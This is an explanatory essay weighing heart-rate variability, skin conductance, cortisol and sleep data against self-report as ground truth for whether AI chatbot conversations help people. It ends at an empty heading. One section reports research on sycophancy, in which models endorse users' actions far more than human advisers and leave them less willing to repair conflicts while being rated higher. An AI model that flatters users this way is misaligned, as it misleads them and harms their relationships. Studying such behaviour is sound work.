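# Physiological measures as ground truth for judging whether AI interactions help people

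## What the bodily measures record and what ground truth would require

Physiological measures record what the body is doing, such as how fast the heart beats, how much the skin sweats, how much of a stress hormone the saliva contains, and how long a person sleeps. Psychologists have used them for decades to study stress, and watches and rings can collect several of them around the clock. Many people now bring their worries to AI chatbots, which raises the question of whether a wristband or saliva sample could confirm someone's report that a twenty-minute conversation helped.

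People may say that a conversation helped them to be polite, because they enjoyed it, or because they expected it to help. In *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, Gellisch and Burr (2025) fed live heartbeat data from a chest strap to one of OpenAI's GPT models because typed words reflect what users choose to say, which may differ from what they experience. But an extra signal can confirm a person's account only if it is ground truth, meaning a measurement that researchers treat as correct and use to check other measurements. For example, an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, is ground truth for a watch's count of heartbeats. Whether any bodily measure could serve as ground truth for "the chatbot helped me" depends first on what that measure records.

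### Heartbeats

An adult heart left to itself would beat about 100 times a minute, but two sets of nerves adjust that pace. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for exertion or danger, speed it up. Parasympathetic nerves, which reach the heart through the vagus nerve and predominate at rest, slow it down. *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* (Quigley, Gianaros and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for a typical 40-year-old at rest. The heart's own pace would put 600 milliseconds between beats. Sympathetic activity shortens that interval by 35 milliseconds and parasympathetic activity lengthens it by 280, which leaves 845 milliseconds, or 71 beats a minute. Heart rate alone is hard to interpret because a faster pulse can come from more sympathetic activity, less parasympathetic activity or both, and people differ in the mixture even when they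 face the same task.

Heart-rate variability (HRV) is the variation in the time between successive beats. Parasympathetic nerves act on the heart in under a second and sympathetic nerves take more than five, according to Shaffer and Ginsberg (2017), in *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms*, so quick changes from one beat to the next are mostly parasympathetic work. That is why people so often read high HRV as a sign of relaxation or recovery. A common figure for it is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. For n intervals between beats, RR₁ to RRₙ, in milliseconds:

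RMSSD = √{ [(RR₂ − RR₁)² + (RR₃ − RR₂)² + … + (RRₙ − RRₙ₋₁)²] / (n − 1) }

Four successive intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds differ by 40, −50 and 40 milliseconds. The squares of these differences are 1,600, 2,500 and 1,600. Their mean is 1,900, and its square root is about 43.6 milliseconds.

RMSSD depends on the order of the beats. If the same four intervals ran from shortest to longest (790, 800, 830, 840), the heart rate would still be about 74 beats a minute, but the differences would be only 10, 30 and 10, and RMSSD would drop to about 19.1. Because the differences are squared, a single error can also distort RMSSD greatly. If a sensor misses the beat between the 840 and the 790 in the original order, it records one false interval of 1,630 milliseconds, and RMSSD rises to about 815. A longer recording dilutes the error, but Quigley and colleagues warn that a single missed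 beat in two minutes can still inflate HRV several fold.

The conventional minimum recording length for RMSSD, a measure of HRV, is five minutes, though researchers have proposed recordings as short as ten seconds. HRV can therefore, in principle, track changes during a twenty-minute conversation. But a reading of 43.6 doesn't by itself show whether a person's HRV is good. The *Systematic Review on HRV Reference Values* notes that there are no generally accepted values for comparing one person with another; comparing a person with their own earlier readings is much easier.

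### Sweat, cortisol and sleep

Electrodermal activity is change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. *Innovations in Electrodermal Activity Data Collection and Signal Processing* explains that the glands on the palms and soles, where sensors usually go, respond more to psychological events than to heat. The signal has two parts, a slow-moving level and abrupt rises on top of it. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement*, a rise began on average 2.87 seconds after a grey screen gave way to a video, and one to five seconds is typical. Skin conductance therefore changes quickly enough for researchers to match a response to a particular message in a chat. It measures arousal (how activated a person is) but not valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state feels), so a good joke and an insult can both raise it.

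Cortisol is a hormone that the adrenal glands release under some kinds of stress. It takes time to build up and pass into saliva, so a swab reflects roughly the preceding 15 to 20 minutes, and levels peak some minutes after a stressful event. Cortisol also follows a daily cycle, high in the morning and low at night, so a person's level will usually fall between nine and eleven in the morning whether or not they use a chatbot. A single sample is therefore close to useless, and even a well-timed series needs a comparison group sampled at the same hour.

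Hair grows about a centimetre a month and takes up cortisol as it grows, so a one-centimetre segment contains a month's total but cannot show how levels varied from day to day. Hair cortisol might suit a study of people who use an AI companion for half a year, but it cannot measure the effect of a single conversation.

The reference method for measuring a night's sleep is polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone and uses them to sort the night into stages. A watch records none of these signals, so its software estimates sleep from wrist movement and pulse, as *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* describes. It is much better at telling sleep from waking than at telling one stage from another.

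### Questionnaires, and a standard way to cause stress

Self-report is what people say about their own state, and one of the best-known questionnaires for stress is the Perceived Stress Scale. Its usual version has ten items about how often, in the past month, life felt uncontrollable, unpredictable or overloaded. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 4 (very often), for a total of 0 to 40. A month is hard to remember accurately, and it is a long period to use for judging one conversation.

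In momentary self-report, also called ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts the person several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment. Researchers can then compare each rating with the heartbeat data from the same few minutes, which they can't do with a monthly total.

The Trier Social Stress Test is a laboratory procedure for inducing stress. Participants get a few minutes to prepare, give a speech, usually as if applying for a job, and then do mental arithmetic aloud while judges watch with blank faces and offer no encouragement. Because the stress has a known start and end, researchers can see whether a measure changes in response and test whether support, such as from a chatbot, speeds recovery.

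### What else changes the readings

HRV responds to many things besides a person's state of mind, and breathing is the most troublesome of them. The heart speeds up as a person breathes in and slows down as the person breathes out. Within the ordinary range of about 7 to 24 breaths a minute, slower or deeper breathing makes that swing larger. A chatbot that leads its user through a slow-breathing exercise can therefore raise measured HRV whether or not the user is any less worried. Quintana and Heathers (2014), in *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, suggest that some of the heart changes seen in emotion research may likewise reflect changes in breathing. RMSSD may be less affected than measures that isolate the breathing rhythm, but Shaffer and Ginsberg call the effect of breathing rate on it uncertain.

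Speech disrupts HRV by disrupting breathing, and even silent mouthing during a hard mental task can do this. Quigley and colleagues advise against comparing the speech phase of the Trier test with a silent baseline. They recommend using the silent preparation period instead, or a baseline in which people talk about something harmless. Standing also lowers parasympathetic activity and raises sympathetic activity compared with sitting. Early versions of the Trier test compared people who stood and spoke with the same people seated and at rest, so some of the apparent stress response came from standing and talking.

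Ghazzal, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting heart rate variability in clinical context*, review many of the other influences:

| Influence | Effect on HRV |
|---|---|
| Exercise | Falls steeply during effort, with RMSSD below 5 ms at roughly half of maximal oxygen uptake; recovery can take hours |
| Fitness | Rises with training, on the pooled evidence of 16 randomised trials |
| Caffeine | Lower in some people who rarely take it, often unchanged in regular users; a few studies found a rise |
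| Alcohol | Falls within 30 to 60 minutes and stays lower during the following night's sleep |
| Tobacco | Falls within minutes of a cigarette |
| A large meal | Can fall for some hours |
| Short sleep | Falls, then recovers over several nights |
| Polluted air | Falls with short-term increases in fine particles |

Age, sex, illness and medication also affect heart rate variability. *Heart rate variability measurement and influencing factors* (Damoun, Amekran and colleagues, 2024) adds time of day, room temperature and noise.

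In a trial of an AI system, these influences fall into two kinds. Some, such as caffeine, fitness and last night's sleep, are already in place when the participant arrives. These should even out between the groups if researchers randomly assign enough people to the chatbot or a comparison activity. The conversation itself causes others, such as speaking, sitting still or breathing slowly, and randomisation does not even these out. If one group talks to a voice assistant while the other reads quietly, the readings may differ because only one group is talking, so the comparison activity has to include talking too.

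### The scores on the watch

Makers of watches and rings also combine these signals into single scores, such as "stress", "recovery" or "readiness". Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* describes a stress level from 0 to 100 that the device derives from HRV while the wearer is inactive. A value above 75 counts as high stress. The page lists training, physical activity, sleep, nutrition and general life stress among the things that affect the number. A reading of 80 might therefore follow a quarrel, a hard training session or a bad night, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

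Google publishes the ingredients of its readiness score (HRV, recent sleep and resting heart rate, each compared with the wearer's own baseline) but not their weights. HRV contributes more than any other input to day-to-day changes in such scores, according to *Disconnection Between Self-Reported Wellbeing and Heart Rate Variability from Wearables*, so most of the influences in the table also affect the scores. Companies also change their formulas. Google has replaced recent activity with resting heart rate, and it warns existing users that their scores for past days may change after the update. WHOOP, a fitness-band company, revised the sleep component of its Recovery score in April 2025. A trial that was running during such a revision would compare "before" and "after" scores on different scales, possibly without anyone noticing.

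Researchers still use these scores, and some acknowledge their limits. The trial protocol *Personalized Machine Learning Intervention to Improve Sleep Quality Using Wearable Technology* makes Samsung's sleep score its main outcome because users see this number and try to improve it. The protocol also acknowledges that outsiders cannot exactly reproduce the score and that nobody has validated the composite against polysomnography. These limits may be tolerable when the aim is to raise the score, but they make it a poor ground truth for a chatbot's benefits, because a researcher would be checking an unknown benefit against an undisclosed formula. RMSSD has its own faults, but anyone with the raw beat intervals can repeat the calculation.

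### Four conditions for ground truth

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users take it to measure, such as stress or well-being. A bathroom scale can be accurate and still have no construct validity as a measure of happiness. To serve as ground truth about whether an AI interaction helped someone, a bodily measure would have to meet four conditions, and so would the person's own report.

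1. *It tracks the intended state.* Researchers first have to say which state they mean, since feeling less stressed, less lonely and better rested are different things. The measure should then follow that state in size as well as direction. This is harder than it sounds. Armario, Labad and Nadal, in *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity*, conclude that most bodily changes under emotional stress do not reflect how intense the stressor is. In rats, several hormones respond to stress by about the same amount whether it is mild or less mild. Corticosterone, the rat's counterpart of cortisol, does climb with mild stress but soon reaches a plateau. They judge heart rate and blood pressure problematic as markers of intensity in animals and humans alike, and skin conductance promising. Their advice is to record at least two markers that are physiologically unrelated,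 because a change in only one may reflect a peculiarity of that one system.

2. *It is accurate.* The device's number has to agree with the reference method, ECG for heartbeats and polysomnography for sleep. Random error is a nuisance that larger samples can overcome. Error that differs between the groups is worse. Wrist sensors lose precision when the wrist moves, so if the chatbot group types for twenty minutes while the comparison group listens to music, the device could produce a difference in HRV between two groups whose hearts behaved identically.

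3. *It responds to the AI interaction and not to something else.* In one demonstration by Gellisch and Burr, the GPT model put an easy general-knowledge question and a hard one to a participant and compared HRV after each answer. They present this as a proof of concept, which is fair, because the HRV figures covered a rolling sixty seconds and so mixed any mental strain with whatever reading, typing and shifting about went on in that minute. Attributing a change to the AI takes a comparison activity with the same posture, the same amount of talking and the same time of day. It also takes a measure whose time span fits the interaction.

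4. *A change in it means that the person is better or worse off.* Ghazzal and colleagues point out that low HRV can come from disease or from a healthy response to a passing demand, and that identical values can arise from quite different underlying states. Higher is not always better either, since some disorders of heart rhythm raise HRV. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to stop ignoring a lump and call a doctor. Heart rate and cortisol may well go up, and the conversation may be the most useful one that person has all year. A chatbot that soothed the worry away would look better on the wristband. Sleep comes closest to meeting this condition, because people want sleep for its own sake and nobody wants RMSSD for its own sake. The other signals matter only so far as they stand in for something slower that people do care about, which makes them surrogate outcomes, and a surrogate needs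 evidence that improving it improves the outcome behind it.

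## The case for judging AI by the body

Advocates of bodily measures can accept that heart rate and cortisol are only proxies for what people care about. They reply that a questionnaire score is also a proxy, and that the person answering may know what the researchers hope to hear. A cortisol reading does not depend on that person's politeness or memory. Advocates therefore argue that if a bodily measure and a questionnaire give different results on whether a chatbot helped, researchers should rely on the bodily measure.

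Much of the case comes from people who build or review tools for managing stress. *The Emerging Roles of AI in Self-Directed Stress Management* (Reyes, Teo and Hartanto, 2026) reviews 35 studies of AI tools that people use without a clinician. According to the review, a core limitation of self-report is that it captures "only brief, time-bound snapshots of experience", whereas sensors in a watch or phone could follow a person all day. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) adds that heart rate and pupil diameter change during a conversation, so they can reveal shifts within one person that a profile drawn up beforehand would miss.

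In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a stress-support chatbot of the same name that reads sleep, heart rate, heart rate variability and activity data from an Oura ring. They argue that everyday stress builds up gradually and often unnoticed. Someone who slept four hours last night may not think to mention it, and an ordinary chatbot has no other way to find out. The ring supplies "an objective longitudinal record independent of participant recall". In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*, Dongre, Neupane and colleagues (2026) also criticize chatbots that rely on typed text. Their app, EmBot, starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. Fifteen mental health experts tried it with simulated stress alerts. Several liked the idea, but experts also warned that too definite an interpretation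 could misrepresent ambiguous data, and that users might give such a system more authority than it deserves.

Neither team lets physiological data override what the user reports. EmBot asks its user to confirm or reject each detected episode, and MEM-STRESS is instructed to favor the participant's own account when it differs from the ring data. Shimgekar and colleagues used questionnaires to test whether their chatbot reduced stress. Over four weeks, scores on the Perceived Stress Scale fell by 14.2% among 30 people with the ring-linked chatbot and by 3.6% among 30 people whose chatbot remembered only past conversations. That difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only the first group wore rings, so the study could not compare physiological changes between the groups. The researchers also did not assign people at random, and one recruitment flyer had offered the chance to try a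 smart ring, which could have raised hopes by itself.

### People who expect help may report it

In a drug trial, a dummy pill can keep participants from knowing which treatment they got. A convincing dummy chatbot is much harder to build, and most researchers testing health apps don't try. *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications*, a review of apps approved for use in German health care, reports that participants in most trials effectively knew whether they had the app. Knowing this can lead patients to give hopeful or polite answers when the main outcome is their own report. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a pilot that combined group therapy with a chatbot, and it lists enthusiasm for a novel tool, which often fades as the tool becomes familiar, among the possible reasons students improved.

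A description alone can change what people think of a system. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), people solved word puzzles believing that an adaptive AI was helping them, although there was no AI. The belief raised their expectations of their own performance, and those expectations persisted after the task. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six language models for three tasks, such as drafting a message to an employer. They first read a page describing the model they were about to use, a stronger one, or a weaker one. Those who read about a stronger model initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 among those who read about a weaker one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the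 finished work depended on which model people actually used, but changes in their impressions followed whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had come to feel in working with it, rather than the quality of the work.

Expectations don't always affect the ratings people give afterwards. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students do a clicking task with the same computer mouse, described in three different ways. In one description, AI was adjusting the cursor using the student's heart rate and perspiration, though nobody was measuring either. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but afterwards they rated its usability and the effort involved no differently, and they clicked no better. A study of 28 people can easily miss a small effect, and clicking on targets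 is very different from talking about one's troubles.

For mental health apps, the best clue to how much people improve without the active treatment comes from sham apps, which look like the real thing but have the active part removed, replaced or weakened. *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* (Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues, 2026) pooled 30 trials with 5,680 participants. In the sham groups, scores on a nine-item depression questionnaire improved by 0.44 standard deviations, or a little under half the typical spread of scores. Not all of this improvement comes from expectation, because people often join a trial when they feel bad and many would have recovered somewhat without an app.

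Self-report does not always favour the treatment either. *Effectiveness of attexis, a digital intervention based on cognitive behavioral therapy*, a report on an app for adults with ADHD, cites a meta-analysis of psychotherapy for depression. In that analysis, clinicians' ratings showed larger effects than patients' own ratings, even when the clinicians did not know who had received the therapy.

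A bodily measure might help detect a polite answer from someone who feels no better, but it cannot separate what the chatbot did from what the user believed it would do. A person who expects relief may actually relax as a result, so their pulse may slow as their reported stress falls. Von Felten and colleagues quote a definition of the placebo effect that covers physiological as well as psychological effects. Separating the chatbot's effect from the placebo effect requires a sham chatbot, and a good sham would make the questionnaire more trustworthy too.

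### People rate flattering answers highly

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users and validate them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants to test how such endorsement affects people.

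In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers had set up the model either to endorse the participant's behaviour or to disapprove of it. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Those whose behaviour the model endorsed rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did (about 25%) and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs (about 10%). They still rated the model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and thought they were more likely to use it again.

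The other two experiments used imagined conflicts and found larger shifts, with participants judging themselves 62% and 43% more in the right. Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

A researcher who took ratings of answer quality as ground truth would thus prefer the model that left people less ready to apologise. This is a serious problem for satisfaction ratings, but it gives only limited support to bodily measures, because Cheng and colleagues detected the harm by asking people different questions and reading what they wrote. They took no bodily measurements, and hearing that one was right could plausibly slow the pulse as well as raise the rating. The comparison also had no neutral model, because people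 often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for flattery.

### Trials of chatbots rest on questionnaires

The next argument is that researchers currently have little other evidence to rely on. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI. The trial randomly assigned 981 people to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic each day (such as what they were most grateful for) or a set impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). They were asked to use the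 chatbot for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.32 minutes.

The four main outcomes were all questionnaire scores:

- loneliness;
- socialising with other people;
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, such as distress at being separated from it;
- problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use that has bad consequences.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. When the researchers held time spent with the chatbot constant, both voice groups ended up a little less lonely and less dependent than the text group, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own. Those who spent longer with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

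The cause of these changes is unclear. Participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use could as easily have resulted from loneliness as caused it. Fang and colleagues also point out that every group had a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season could explain the overall fall in loneliness.

An advocate of bodily measures can fairly object that the trial logged how long people talked but relied entirely on their own answers to measure loneliness. Twenty-eight nights of sleep data would have provided some outside check on how they were doing. But sleep data would not have made up for the missing comparison group or shown why some people talked for longer. Fang and colleagues also define loneliness as a subjective experience of isolation, however much company a person actually has, so it is hard to see how a cortisol reading could show that someone who reports being lonely is not.

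The broader evidence also relies largely on self-report. Feng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, reviewed 31 randomised trials of chatbots among adolescents and young adults and could pool 26 of them. Chatbots reduced stress by 0.41 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.50), and reduced depression and anxiety by similar amounts. Such trials normally measure all three with questionnaires. Other outcomes in the review, such as positive and negative affect, life satisfaction and belief in one's own abilities, can hardly be measured except by self-report.

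Feng and colleagues included only trials whose control groups had no chatbot. Those participants had a waiting list, their usual care or something to read, so they could generally tell that they were not getting the chatbot. The figure of 0.41 accounts for people who would have improved anyway, because the control groups had just as long to recover, but not for the effect of expecting a chatbot to help. Subtracting the 0.44 from the sham apps would not correct for this, because 0.44 is a change in depression over time within one group, while 0.41 is a difference in stress between groups.

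Trials of particular products also rely on self-report. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for 21 days, and surveyed them about loneliness, self-esteem and their social lives. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app called Flourish on students and found, by questionnaire, that it increased low-arousal positive feelings, such as calm. Of the reported benefits, a gain in calm should be the most likely to show up in heart rate or HRV.

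### Cortisol distinguishes hostile from friendly treatment

Bodily measures can settle whether AI interactions help people only if they respond to how a person is treated in conversation. Cortisol does, at least on average across a group. The evidence comes from comparing the Trier Social Stress Test with a "friendly" version, in which people still give a talk and do sums in front of a panel, but the panel is supportive.

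In *Machine learning-based detection of acute psychosocial stress from body posture and movements*, Richer, Koch and colleagues (2024) put 39 people through both versions on consecutive afternoons, in random order. In the standard version, the two judges wore lab coats, and participants had to count backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17, starting again after every mistake. In the friendly version, the panel chatted with participants about their careers and had them count upwards in steps of 15. The researchers took saliva samples and gave questionnaires before and after each session. The table shows the effect sizes as Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples.

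| Measure | Change after the standard test | Change after the friendly version | Difference between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salivary cortisol | 1.03 | 0.07 (could be chance) | 1.14 |
| Reported anxiety | 0.83 | −0.28 (could be chance) | 1.17 |
| Reported negative feelings | 0.73 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

Both versions had the same three five-minute phases (preparation, interview and sums), so most of the cortisol difference probably comes from how the panel behaved, and some from the harder sums. This suggests that the tone of a conversation can affect the body. But the questionnaires separated the two versions about as well as cortisol did. In a pilot with 20 people they did better, with a difference of 1.62 for anxiety against 0.75 for cortisol.

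Advocates can answer that participants may have reported anxiety because an unfriendly panel was obviously meant to cause it, and that the cortisol result shows they weren't only reporting what was expected. This is a good reply, but it uses cortisol to support the questionnaire and gives no reason to prefer cortisol. The results are also group averages, so they don't show whether the people with the largest rises in cortisol felt worst. And the result may not carry over to a watch, because Richer and colleagues note that the friendly version can still change heart rate and HRV.

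The rise in cortisol after the standard test is well established. *A meta-analysis of salivary cortisol responses in the Trier Social Stress Test* (Gu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) combined 76 groups of healthy adults, 5,171 people in total, and found an average increase from baseline to peak of 0.93 standard deviations. The increase was larger in men than in women. Smaller studies tended to give more erratic results, and one of two statistical tests suggested that studies with weak results were missing. When Gu and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 32 studies that might be missing, the estimate dropped to 0.55, which is still a substantial increase. They conclude that the bias was not considerable. That seems generous, because the confidence intervals for the two estimates (0.82 to 1.04 and 0.41 to 0.70) don't overlap.

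A supportive chat with an AI is much milder than ten minutes in front of a stony-faced panel, so its effect on cortisol is likely to be smaller, and smaller effects take larger trials to detect. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two separate groups needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That is 16 people per group for an effect of 1.0, about 95 for 0.41 (the average effect of chatbots on reported stress), and 400 for 0.2. A small trial that found no change in cortisol would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the chatbot helped.

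### Predicting illness is different from preventing it

In studies that follow large groups for years, people with low heart rate variability or short sleep tend to have more heart disease and die earlier. So an improvement in either could seem more important than a few points on a mood scale.

But these studies compare different people, whereas a chatbot trial measures change in the same person. Suppose people with a resting RMSSD of 20 milliseconds have more heart attacks over ten years than people with 40. The first group is probably also older and less fit, and may include more smokers and more people who are already ill. Any of these factors could cause both the low HRV and the heart attacks. A chatbot that raises someone's RMSSD from 20 to 25 for 15 minutes doesn't change their age, fitness, smoking or existing illness.

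Exercise lowers HRV during the effort and raises it only with training, so anyone who judged running by HRV during the run would wrongly advise people to stop. A difficult but useful conversation might also lower HRV at first and raise it later, while a soothing one might do the reverse.

Sleep is a somewhat better case, because a good night is worth having whatever happens later. But the long-term risk is associated with how a person usually sleeps, and one better night after a chat is weak evidence of that. To conclude that a single conversation improves health, researchers would have to show that the change lasts or recurs, and that changing sleep or HRV in this way reduces illness.

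Questionnaire answers can also be linked to later health. Fang and colleagues cite a nearly 30% higher risk of death among people with chronic loneliness, which researchers identify through questionnaires. So even if predicting illness made a measure a good standard for judging chatbots, that would not favour physiological measures over people's own reports.

### What would make the case

The experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests a fair test of the first argument. Researchers could give all participants the same supportive chatbot, describe it as excellent to half of them and mediocre to the other half, and record both a bodily measure and a stress rating. If the trial is large enough to detect a difference in either measure and only the ratings differ, then the bodily measure avoids a bias that affects the ratings. If both differ, expectation affects the bodily measure as well.

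The measure would also have to identify which chatbot does people more good, since even a random number would avoid that bias. Researchers could compare a flattering chatbot with a candid one, as Cheng and colleagues did, and check some weeks later whether participants had made up with the other person. The most important cases are those where the bodily measure and the participant's answers disagree straight after the chat. To justify trusting the measure over the answers, advocates need to show that it usually predicts the outcome better in those cases.

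## The case for the person's own report as the standard

Most people who bring a worry to a chatbot feel bad and want to feel better. The main reason to treat their own report as the standard is that they know whether they feel better afterwards, whereas a wristband can only estimate it. LeDoux and Hofmann (2018), in *Den subjektive opplevelsen av emosjoner*, argue that the feeling is the essence of an emotion, and that behaviour and bodily changes are "at best, indirect indicators" of it. On their view, asking people is the most direct way to find out what they feel.

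Self-report is direct but fallible, as the experiments on flattery and expectation showed. It is easier to defend as the standard if we split "the chatbot helped me" into two claims. The first, "I feel less tense than I did an hour ago", describes the person's own state, and a careful defender of self-report gives the person authority only over this claim. The second, "the chatbot is the reason", is about cause. Users are badly placed to judge it because they can't know how they would have felt after an hour of doing something else, so settling it takes a randomised trial.

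### Treating the body without treating the feeling

Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* that subjective fear "is what the emotion fear is", rather than just one component of it. Beta-blockers, for example, can slow a racing heart and steady trembling hands without necessarily making the person less anxious. A researcher who took heart rate as ground truth would conclude that the drug had removed a patient's fear of giving a speech, even if the patient still dreaded it.

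They also blame reliance on bodily signs for the failure of decades of research to produce effective new anxiety drugs. Animals can't describe their feelings, so researchers screened drugs by their effects on behaviour and physiology, assuming that a single brain circuit produced the behaviour, the physiological responses and the feeling of fear. This explanation is plausible, but drugs fail for many reasons, and the history doesn't show that a search guided by people's feelings would have gone better.

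The psychologist Peter Lang noticed the same mismatches between people's reports and their bodily responses, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated fear as a set of responses in speech, behaviour and the body, and placed feelings "beyond the pale of direct scientific inquiry". The dispute continues. Mobbs (2019) led an exchange among specialists on how to define fear, after LeDoux's position had reopened the question.

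Researchers can run a chatbot trial without settling whether a racing heart is part of fear. Even if it is, a chatbot that slowed users' hearts but left their feeling of dread would have treated the part that most users care about less.

### Reading distress from a racing heart

Distress often raises heart rate, but a raised heart rate doesn't necessarily mean that a person is distressed. Measles causes a fever, yet a child with a fever probably doesn't have measles. A signal is weaker evidence of a condition when it often appears without the condition, or when the condition is rare.

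Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a wearable's "stress" signal appears in 80% of the moments when its wearer is distressed and in 40% of all other moments, and that the wearer is distressed in 10% of moments. Bayes' rule gives the probability of distress once the signal has appeared:

P(distress | signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18

In 1,000 moments, the wearer is distressed in 100, and the signal appears in 80 of those. It also appears in 360 of the other 900, so only 80 of the 440 signals, or about 18%, mark distress. The signal still gives some information, since its presence raises the probability of distress from 10% to 18% and its absence lowers it to under 4%. But anyone who told the wearer "you are distressed" each time the signal appeared would be wrong more than four times out of five.

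If researchers arranged for half of the moments in a laboratory experiment to be distressing, the same signal would give a probability of 67%. A sensor can therefore do well in a stress experiment and still raise mostly false alarms on an ordinary working day.

The signal's ambiguity also shrinks the difference a trial measures between groups, even though the trial doesn't need to identify any particular distressed moment. If a chatbot halves the share of distressed moments from 10% to 5%, the share of moments with the signal falls only from 44% to 42%. By the 16/d² rule of thumb, detecting that difference takes about 9,800 independent moments in each group, compared with about 440 if researchers could count the distressed moments directly. No questionnaire counts them perfectly, but one with a good deal of error could still do better than this signal.

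A larger sample wouldn't solve the other problem. Suppose the chatbot also keeps people mentally busier, so that the signal appears in 43% of their undistressed moments instead of 40%. The overall share then rises to almost 45%. The chatbot would appear slightly harmful by this measure even though it had halved distress.

### Excitement, effort and fear

The 40% in that example represents everything else that speeds up the heart. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, the psychologist Eiko Fried says that a person with a raised heartbeat could be "afraid or excited, stressed or sexually aroused". These are all high-arousal states, but they differ in valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant they feel, which is what matters to someone who wants to feel better.

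In a 1962 experiment, the psychologists Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer induced bodily arousal with injections of adrenaline, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Participants who had no explanation for their arousal could be led into euphoria or anger, depending on the situation. Critics have since questioned the statistics. Taken at face value, the result means that researchers could not have distinguished the euphoric participants from the angry ones by pulse. It is also a problem for self-report, because it suggests that circumstances can easily sway what people say they feel, and a warm, attentive chatbot is one such circumstance. A defender of self-report can answer that the circumstances changed the feeling itself, so the reports were accurate.

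Effort also makes heart rate harder to interpret as a measure of stress. Armario and colleagues describe an experiment in which heart rate rose more during a hard mental task than an easy one, but fell when the problems were impossible. They suggest that heart rate reflected how actively people engaged with the problem more than how stressful it was. In similar experiments, people's stress ratings rose as the tasks got harder, but blood pressure tracked this increase only partly, and heart rate tracked it even less well. A chatbot user working hard on a painful decision could therefore have a faster pulse than one who has given up.

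Bodily measures sometimes do track stress. When researchers increased the number of people judging a speech from none to one to four, the seated speakers' heart rate and cortisol rose at each step. Medical students' cortisol and anxiety were both higher before the more important of two exams. In another comparison, however, medical students reported more stress after a simulated emergency than after public speaking, but their cortisol response was no stronger.

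Armario and colleagues recommend using both questionnaires and biological measures. Reported stress often doesn't match the biological response, so a questionnaire can't show how hard an experience has been on the body. The user's own report is therefore the wrong standard for judging whether months with an AI companion put strain on the heart or the hormonal system.

The claim that the heart registers only arousal is also too strong. In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* (Cuve, Harper and colleagues, 2023), 51 people looked at 56 emotional pictures for six seconds each and rated how pleasant and how intense their reaction was. Pupil size followed intensity but not pleasantness, whereas heart rate did follow pleasantness. However, participants sat with their heads on a chin rest and looked at one picture at a time, which is very different from having a conversation.

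The direction of the effect is also unreliable. Cuve and colleagues note that anxiety can raise heart rate while some other unpleasant states slow it, so a researcher using heart rate to judge a chatbot would have to know in advance whether it should rise or fall. When they analysed ratings and bodily signals together, they found one pattern that the two shared and a second that was almost entirely bodily, so some of what the sensors recorded was systematic but had little to do with what people said they felt.

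### Looking for a bodily pattern for each emotion

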